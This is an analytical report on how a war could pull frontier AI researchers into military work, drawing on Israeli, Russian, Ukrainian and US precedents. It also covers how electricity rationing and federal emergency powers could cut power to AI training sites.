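Armies usually call up reservists by unit and military training, so a machine-learning researcher who once trained as a tank driver may spend the war driving a tank instead of doing research. But Israel has large intelligence units, and many of their former soldiers now work for technology companies.

The New York Times reported in April 2025 that reservists from Google, Microsoft and Meta had worked on AI with full-time soldiers of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. The unit set up a centre called the Studio to match experts with projects. The tools included software that could recognise partly hidden or injured faces, and a chatbot that searched Arabic messages and social media. Google said that its employees' work as reservists was not connected to the company.

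Some of this work produced results quickly. According to the newspaper, engineers improved an audio tool that estimated a caller's location from sounds in a phone call, and used it within weeks of the Hamas attack to find a commander, Ibrahim Biari. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that the air strike that killed him on 31 October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians.

The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also built a large language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. Ordinary models worked much better in formal Arabic than in the dialects people use on the phone. The unit brought in reservists who had worked on language models at leading companies. Ori Goshen, joint head of AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model developer, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during their service.

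These reports are the most direct evidence that, in a war, people who build general AI models can be moved to building military tools within months. They don't show how many people were involved, but the number was probably small, since a team of a few dozen can adapt an existing model. Israeli reservists who had served in Unit 8200 could start almost immediately because they already had clearances and knew its systems, an advantage that most American AI researchers lack.

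### Russia and Ukraine

Russia tried to keep its programmers out of the army. A March 2022 decree let young men at approved IT companies postpone their compulsory service. That September, when Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists for the war in Ukraine, the defence ministry exempted graduates in many IT, telecommunications and banking jobs.

Many programmers left anyway. An industry association told parliament in March 2022 that 50,000 to 70,000 had already gone. In December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, put the number abroad at about 100,000, or roughly 10% of IT companies' staff, and said that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies, though he had a reason to play down the loss. People left because of sanctions and opposition to the war as well as fear of being sent to fight, so the exemptions may still have prevented a larger exodus.

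By these figures, Russia lost a larger share of its programmers to emigration than Israel's technology companies lost to the call-up at its height, and the loss lasted longer. A programmer who had moved to Yerevan or Belgrade could still write software remotely for a Moscow bank, but probably couldn't do secret work for the Russian army.

Ukraine closed its borders to most men aged 18 to 60 when Russia invaded, and did not reopen them to men under 23 until August 2025. An employer the government considers critical can usually exempt half of its draft-eligible staff from mobilization, and IT companies can qualify under certain conditions. There were about 300,000 Ukrainian IT specialists, according to a 2023 industry study, and roughly a fifth of them were abroad, some since before the invasion. Ukraine's computer services exports rose to $7.3 billion in 2022, then fell to $6.7 billion in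 2023 and about $6.4 billion in 2024. Reluctant foreign customers and a weak world market for software explain some of the fall.

Volunteers did some of Ukraine's most useful military software work. Aerorozvidka, a group of drone enthusiasts and IT specialists founded in 2014, helped create Delta, a system that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on one map. The army later took over Delta. These engineers joined without a draft because the war was close to their homes.

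### Why an American call-up would miss most researchers

The United States has had no draft since 1973, and Congress would have to pass a law to restart it. Existing plans would draft men turning 20 first, then those aged 21 to 25. Most experienced AI researchers are older than that. The government has also had a standby plan since 1987 to draft doctors, nurses and other medical staff up to the age of 44. Congress has not ordered a similar plan for AI specialists, though it presumably could.

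Calling up existing reservists would take very few people from the labs. About 750,000 Americans serve part-time in the National Guard and reserves, or 0.2% of the population. If AI researchers served at the same rate, calling up every reservist would take about six out of 3,000.

During the Second World War, the government used draft exemptions to steer scientists. More than 6,000 local boards decided whose civilian work was essential. A physicist had a good case for exemption if he worked on an OSRD contract, and a much weaker one if his research had no military use. Physicists were legally free to choose their jobs, but the exemptions gave them a strong reason to choose war work. In early 1944, when the army needed young men, the government withdrew most occupational deferments from those under 26, and laboratories had to fight for exceptions.

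The army also returned some drafted scientists and technicians to technical work. Its Special Engineer Detachment, formed in 1943, assigned them to the atomic bomb project. About 1,800 of its members were at Los Alamos by August 1945.

A modern government could use deferments in the same way. If it exempted only engineers on defence contracts, people would move from frontier research to military projects without being ordered to. If it also treated frontier training as essential, researchers would have a reason to stay at the labs, because they could be drafted if they resigned.

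### Part-time officers and a draft website

Recent American schemes rely on volunteers. In June 2025 the Army Reserve created Detachment 201 and made four technology executives lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's head of research. The army expected about 120 hours a year from each, or 480 in total, which is about a quarter of one full-time job. Their advice and contacts may be far more valuable than their hours, but the labs they came from would lose very little working time.

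Other programmes recruit beginners. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes a "War Force" of young people who join for two years. A similar government-wide programme, Tech Force, had about 500 engineers at work in November 2026, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In May it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had also suggested an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force.

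NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, came closer to drawing on the labs' own staff. It gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, 120 days to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. In March, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) had proposed a similar "Tech Force Reserve" that would not interrupt members' private careers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the plan as recognition that the government can't permanently employ all the AI experts it would need in a crisis.

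The deadline of 3 October required OPM only to begin. A law firm's summary on Mondaq noted that the memorandum doesn't explain how to create the reserve, and *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) listed security clearances, intellectual property and private-sector pay among the obstacles. On 1 December OPM briefly put a draft recruitment website online, apparently by mistake. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a Washington Sun report based on screenshots. Volunteers, who would have to be American citizens with clearances, would keep their jobs and advise the Pentagon in emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail.

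Officials said that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. The rule would keep an engineer from steering contracts to her company, but it could also waste much of what she knows. If Claude gave strange answers during a war, the rule might exclude the people best able to explain why, who would be at Anthropic. The Pentagon would then have to get their help through a contract, as the NSA apparently did with the company's engineers.

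The citizenship rule would exclude many others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that a significant portion of AI experts in the United States are not citizens. It adds that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, which is longer than the main air campaign against Iran lasted. Security clearances are also slow, so a reserve could respond quickly only if its members were cleared before the war started.

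If 300 of 3,000 frontier researchers joined such a reserve and each gave two weeks a year, the labs would lose only about 0.4% of their researchers' time in peacetime. In a war, the reserve's membership list would make it much easier to ask for all 300 full-time.

### Losing a tenth of the researchers

Nobody has published a count of the people who do frontier research. The figure of 3,000 is based on the assumption that each of the five largest labs has about 600 people who design models, run the main experiments or build the software for large training runs. It excludes salespeople, most product engineers and support staff. The true number could easily be half that or twice that.

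The effect of losing a tenth of them depends on who leaves and how much the work depends on people rather than computing power. Research speed might be proportional to the amount of skilled work, or to the square root of the product of skilled work and computing power, in which case doubling skilled work alone would raise the speed by only about 41%. The table shows how long a normal 12 months of progress would take under each assumption if the labs keep all their GPUs. It also assumes that the best 300 researchers do 40% of the valuable work, which is a made-up figure.

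| Who leaves | Speed follows skilled work | Speed follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 300 typical researchers | 13.3 months | 12.6 months |
| The best 300 | 20 months | 15.5 months |

An army that took people at random would therefore delay the labs by a few weeks a year, while one that recruited the best could delay them by several months. Military recruiters would want the best people, but lab managers would decide whom to release and would want to keep them.

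The table may understate the damage from random losses, because people in a team depend on each other. Suppose the 3,000 work in 300 teams of ten, and each team's main project stalls if it loses either of two key members. If one researcher in ten leaves at random, the chance that a team keeps both is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. About 57 teams' main projects would stall until somebody learned the missing person's job. AI agents with access to the code and the records of past experiments might shorten that delay, if the lab had GPUs to run them.

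A short absence would matter much less. If the labs lost 300 typical researchers for only three months, roughly as long as Israeli developers were away in 2023, they would lose 2.5% of a year's staff time, or about nine days.

The armed forces might not want as many as 300, which is 50 times the number of Anthropic engineers reported inside the NSA in June 2026. Most military work with a finished model needs good programmers who understand the armed forces' data, and there are far more such programmers than frontier researchers. Demand for the researchers would rise if the armed forces wanted to retrain models on secret data, or if an enemy found a way to make the models fail.

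### Volunteers, conscripts and people who leave

In a war for national survival, many researchers would probably volunteer. American physicists left their universities to work on radar and the bomb largely by choice. Volunteers also work harder than people who resent being there. But volunteering is harder for a government to control, and the volunteers might all come from the team the country most needs to keep intact.

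Other researchers would move away from military work. Protests by Google's employees helped end its role in Maven in 2018, and about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. A lab that took on much military work might lose such people to a rival that did less, or to a university. Losing them would slow frontier scaling at that lab but might speed it up at the rival.

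Compulsion could drive people out of the country. A foreign researcher in San Francisco can usually go home, and several leading labs already have offices in London or Zurich where she might keep working. Washington could ban American citizens from leaving, as Ukraine did with most of its men, but stopping foreigners would be much harder to justify. Russia's experience suggests that a government should promise exemptions before it frightens people, since those who have moved their families abroad may not return when the rules improve.

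Many foreign researchers might stay at the labs because the armed forces couldn't use them. In 1940 Britain kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had fled the Nazis, away from secret radar work because they came from enemy countries. That left them time to study uranium, and they calculated that a bomb might need far less of it than physicists had assumed. Their memorandum led to the British report that persuaded Vannevar Bush. If clearance rules sent an AI lab's citizens to military projects and left its foreign researchers to work on the next model, frontier research would continue with a smaller staff, and the government would depend on people it had refused to clear.

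## Who gets the electricity?

A lab that kept all its GPUs and researchers through a war would still have to stop work if the grid operator cut off its electricity. Grids store very little power, so power stations have to generate almost exactly as much as customers are using at any moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). If it falls too far, power stations disconnect automatically to prevent damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region. An operator who runs short may have only minutes to choose which customers to disconnect.

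A grid operator that needs to save electricity may be tempted to cut off training sites because they are so large. Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site can use more power than San Diego, so cutting off that one customer could save as much electricity as a city uses.

Such a cut counts as diversion only if the electricity goes to the war effort, for example to an arms factory rather than to home heating. Military AI would add little to the competition for electricity, since the 77,000 GPUs estimated earlier for agents need only about 77 megawatts. Factories and military bases would need far more.

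### American power in two world wars

In the First World War, chemical and steel plants around Niagara Falls and Buffalo left some of their machinery idle for lack of electricity. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) puts the shortfall at only about 15 megawatts, or what 15,000 GPUs use today. Other districts had power to spare but no lines to send it through. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) explains that Congress had this experience in mind when it gave the Federal Power Commission emergency powers over utilities in 1935.

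President Roosevelt ordered a survey of wartime power needs in 1938. The commission then proposed new power stations and a network of lines between regions. The War Department objected that the network would take resources from rearmament, but the commission's plan won. In June 1941 the commission declared an emergency in the south-east and issued ten orders in one day, including one for a new circuit between a Duke Power substation and one belonging to an aluminium company. It used its emergency powers 22 times during the war.

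Making aluminium for aircraft took large amounts of electricity. A plant in Arkansas required 120 megawatts in a state that had only 100, so eleven utilities agreed to pool their power. In May 1942 the War Production Board's Order L-94 made every utility run its plants and exchange electricity in the way that best served war production and essential civilian uses. The companies kept their power stations but lost much of their control over running them. A similar pool in the north-west supplied shipyards, aircraft factories and the Hanford plutonium plant. At Oak Ridge the army built its own power station of about 240 megawatts, partly because even a short interruption could disrupt one of the uranium plants.

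Albion Alumni's *Electrical Power* states that American generation grew 73% between 1939 and 1944 and that the country never needed rationing. The claim about rationing is roughly true of power for existing homes, but officials did restrict some uses. The Federal Register (1942) lists a priorities order for electric power around Niagara. The Office of War Utilities (1943) allowed certain new farm connections only if they would substantially raise production or save labour, and it scored farms by their livestock. Emanuel and colleagues report that factories changed their shifts to cope with occasional voltage drops and limits on their power.

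In January 1945 James Byrnes, the US director of war mobilisation, called for an end to "all nonessential lighting", according to the La Crosse Public Library. Shop windows and advertising signs stayed dark from February until Germany surrendered in May. The purpose was to save coal, which produced about two-thirds of the country's electricity.

Even favoured industries lost power when low water reduced the supply. TIME's *Short Circuit* reported that during the Korean War the Columbia River fell to its lowest level in 20 years, and aluminium companies had to cut their north-western output by as much as 10%.

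Wartime growth in generation averaged about 13.5 gigawatts, roughly what 13 AI data centers the size of New Carlisle can use. Roosevelt's officials got most of it by building power stations, which took years. A modern government could get that much within hours by switching off AI data centers, but nobody knows how much electricity a modern war economy would need.

### Ukraine's outage schedules

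Ukraine has had to ration electricity much more severely. Ukrainian officials have reported more than 1,000 attacks on the grid since February 2022, according to Emanuel and colleagues. When supply is short, the national grid operator sets a limit for each region. Local companies divide their customers into groups and switch them off in turn, usually for a few hours at a time, on schedules they publish beforehand. After a heavy attack, the companies abandon the schedules and cut off whichever customers they have to.

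Regional authorities keep lists of critical users, such as hospitals, waterworks and arms factories, which stay connected if possible. Being listed is valuable, so the lists tend to grow. In late 2025 the government ordered officials to review them so that households could have more power. Since 2024, companies that import most of their electricity have also been able to avoid the scheduled cuts.

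An AI lab would benefit from that last rule, because it can afford expensive electricity. But it would be easier to cut off than most Ukrainian businesses. A shop may keep its power because it happens to share a line with a hospital, whereas a gigawatt training site has its own connection to the high-voltage grid, so an operator can disconnect it without affecting anyone else.

### The Iran war's effect on electricity prices

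The Iran war raised energy prices, but it didn't force American grid operators to choose between military and civilian customers. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%, Epoch AI reported in April 2026. American gas prices stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't buy more of its gas.

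Higher prices also do little harm to existing data centres. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, while its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000. A 70% rise in electricity prices would add about $700. Epoch AI therefore thought existing sites in Europe and Asia were unlikely to close. Planned sites were more exposed, because a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some projects, especially those of smaller cloud companies with weak finances.

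Some of those projects might move to the United States, and so might data centres that investors no longer want to build in the Gulf after Iran's strikes there. A foreign war could then add demand to American grids, even if American electricity stayed cheap.

AI can also outbid most war industries. A gigawatt used for a year could make about 600,000 tonnes of aluminium, which is close to the annual output of all American smelters and would be worth $2.4 billion at $4,000 a tonne. The same electricity could run a million GPUs, which would earn about $26 billion at $3 an hour each. A government that wanted the aluminium more would have to order the electricity sent to smelters, because on the open market it would go to the GPUs.

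### Who can cut off an American data centre?

Apart from the Defense Production Act, the main federal power over electricity in a war is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a provision Congress created in 1935. The energy secretary now holds this power. During a war or an emergency, he can order temporary connections and any "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity that he thinks will best meet the need, without giving notice or holding a hearing. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Date in Infamy and PUF* says a trade journal noted in January 1942 that a declaration of war brought such powers into operation automatically. Lawyers might dispute whether an undeclared war does the same, but the secretary could declare an emergency.

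The Trump administration has used section 202(c) mainly to increase supply. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant of about 1,500 megawatts to stay open a week before it was due to close. Klass and Owen report that the department had never before issued such an order on its own initiative. Similar orders followed for other old plants. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes coal, puts the cost of keeping the plants running at about $550 million a year, according to Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*

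In 2026 the department began to use the same authority on data centres. During a January storm it let the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, call on their backup generators. Within days it sent similar orders to the utility Duke Energy and to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) calls this a novel approach that could force data centres to run on diesel. The department issued another order for PJM in May and one for a heatwave in early July (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order also covered large customers' backup power.

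The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (May 2026) shows when data centres could lose grid power in a shortage. PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at the peak on 18 May. It would first use nearly all its other tools, such as starting every available power station and calling on customers who had agreed to use less. It could then tell data centres and other large users to switch to their own generators. It would begin rolling blackouts of ordinary customers only after that. The order exempted generators that serve a critical need, including those at defence sites, hospitals and water plants. It didn't mention AI research, but a company might argue that a hall of military GPUs was a defence site.

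These orders last only days, and they work only if a data centre has generators. PJM wanted a lasting rule that would let it cut power to new large users who hadn't arranged matching new generation. On 9 October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, rejected most of the plan. It found that this rule intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). That leaves the question largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). In November grid operators sent FERC new proposals, some of them on flexible power use (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

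A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, already requires data centres and other large, non-critical users to accept power cuts when the grid operator has to disconnect customers, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The law also lets the operator pay users of 75 megawatts or more to reduce their demand earlier. The compulsory cuts apply only to sites connected after 31 December 2025, according to Pillsbury, so older training sites are exempt. The newer group could become very large, although many of the planned projects will never be built. In October 2025, large users with a combined demand of 205 gigawatts were waiting to connect in Texas, and data centres made up 70% of that, according to Brown, Gerbas and Irvin (2025).

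### Generators and flexible training

A site with its own generators can keep working after a power cut, but probably not for long on diesel. At full load, a gigawatt site would burn about 6.5 million litres a day, or about 190 tanker lorries' worth. That is about 1% of the diesel the United States uses each day, and an army at war would want the fuel for its vehicles. Training sites may also have fewer generators than sites that serve customers. In January 2026 the Energy Department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation (Click2Houston, 2026), but this includes generators at other kinds of business.

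Gas turbines can run for months if the pipeline keeps working, as xAI's do at Colossus 2. But a lab with its own turbines could still lose its electricity, because the energy secretary can order a generator to supply the grid. In July 2026 Texas regulators ruled that an emergency cut to a data centre with its own power plant can be larger than the plant's capacity, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*.

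Labs could reduce the conflict by using less power when electricity is short. Grids need their full capacity for only a small part of the year, mostly on very hot or cold days. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, usually for about two hours at a time. If they gave up 1%, the grids could take on 126 gigawatts. The estimate assumes that power stations and lines work normally, which they might not in a war.

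A training cluster can free up electricity without shutting down. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI lowered the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours by slowing work that could wait and leaving urgent jobs alone. A lab could slow a training run in the same way, but a chatbot's users would notice the delay.

### What would a 5% cut cost?

Take a 1-gigawatt site with a million GPUs that loses power for 5% of the year, or 438 hours. This is twenty times the smallest cut in the Duke estimate, so it represents a serious shortage. Assume that the lab saves its work before each cut and needs three hours to restart, as in the earlier example. The cost then depends mostly on how the operator spreads the cuts:

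| How the site loses power | Hours of work lost | Extra days for a year's training |
|---|---|---|
| One cut of about 18 days | 441 | 19 |
| About 110 cuts of four hours | 770 | 35 |
| 438 cuts of one hour | 1,752 | 91 |
| A quarter less power for a fifth of the year | 175 | 7 |

The option in the last row saves as much electricity over the year as the others. It assumes that GPUs with a quarter less power work only 10% more slowly, which is plausible because chips are least efficient near full speed. But it frees only 250 megawatts at any one time, so a grid operator who needed a gigawatt would have to slow down four such sites.

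At $3 per GPU-hour, the 438 hours of computing would be worth about $1.3 billion, while the electricity would cost roughly $50 million. A lab would therefore pay a great deal to avoid the cuts. Still, a delay of 19 to 35 days is fairly small compared with what a long loss of chips could cause, and a leader could accept it without abandoning frontier scaling.

### When AI would lose power first

Frontier training would probably be among the first uses to lose power in a power shortage lasting hours or days. A lab can resume a paused run within hours, but if an aluminium smelter loses power for more than four or five hours, the metal in it can solidify, and repairs may take months. Few voters would notice a pause in training. Leaders who expected a short war would have even less reason to protect training.

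The risk also depends heavily on where the site is. Emanuel and colleagues put American generating capacity at roughly 1,250 gigawatts, but the lines between regions can carry only about 85. If an enemy damaged the grid in one region, spare power stations elsewhere might not be able to replace the lost electricity. The US government has warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, has already gained access to American infrastructure, including the grid. A training site near a damaged substation could lose power even if the president considered it the country's most important project.

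If a shortage lasted months, leaders would have time to draw up a list of protected users, and AI companies would lobby hard to be on it. They would have a good chance with the present administration, which has kept coal plants open while citing AI's growing need for electricity. The atomic bomb project got the power it needed once the government accepted it as a war project, and leaders who believed that frontier AI could decide a war would probably treat it the same way. Leaders would be less likely to protect AI if arms factories were idle, unless they expected the next model within months.

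Labs could also try to protect their power supply by taking on military work. Officials would hesitate to switch off a training site where an army ran its agents. But they could leave the site 77 megawatts for the army's 77,000 GPUs and cut the other 923, so the military work would continue while the training stopped.
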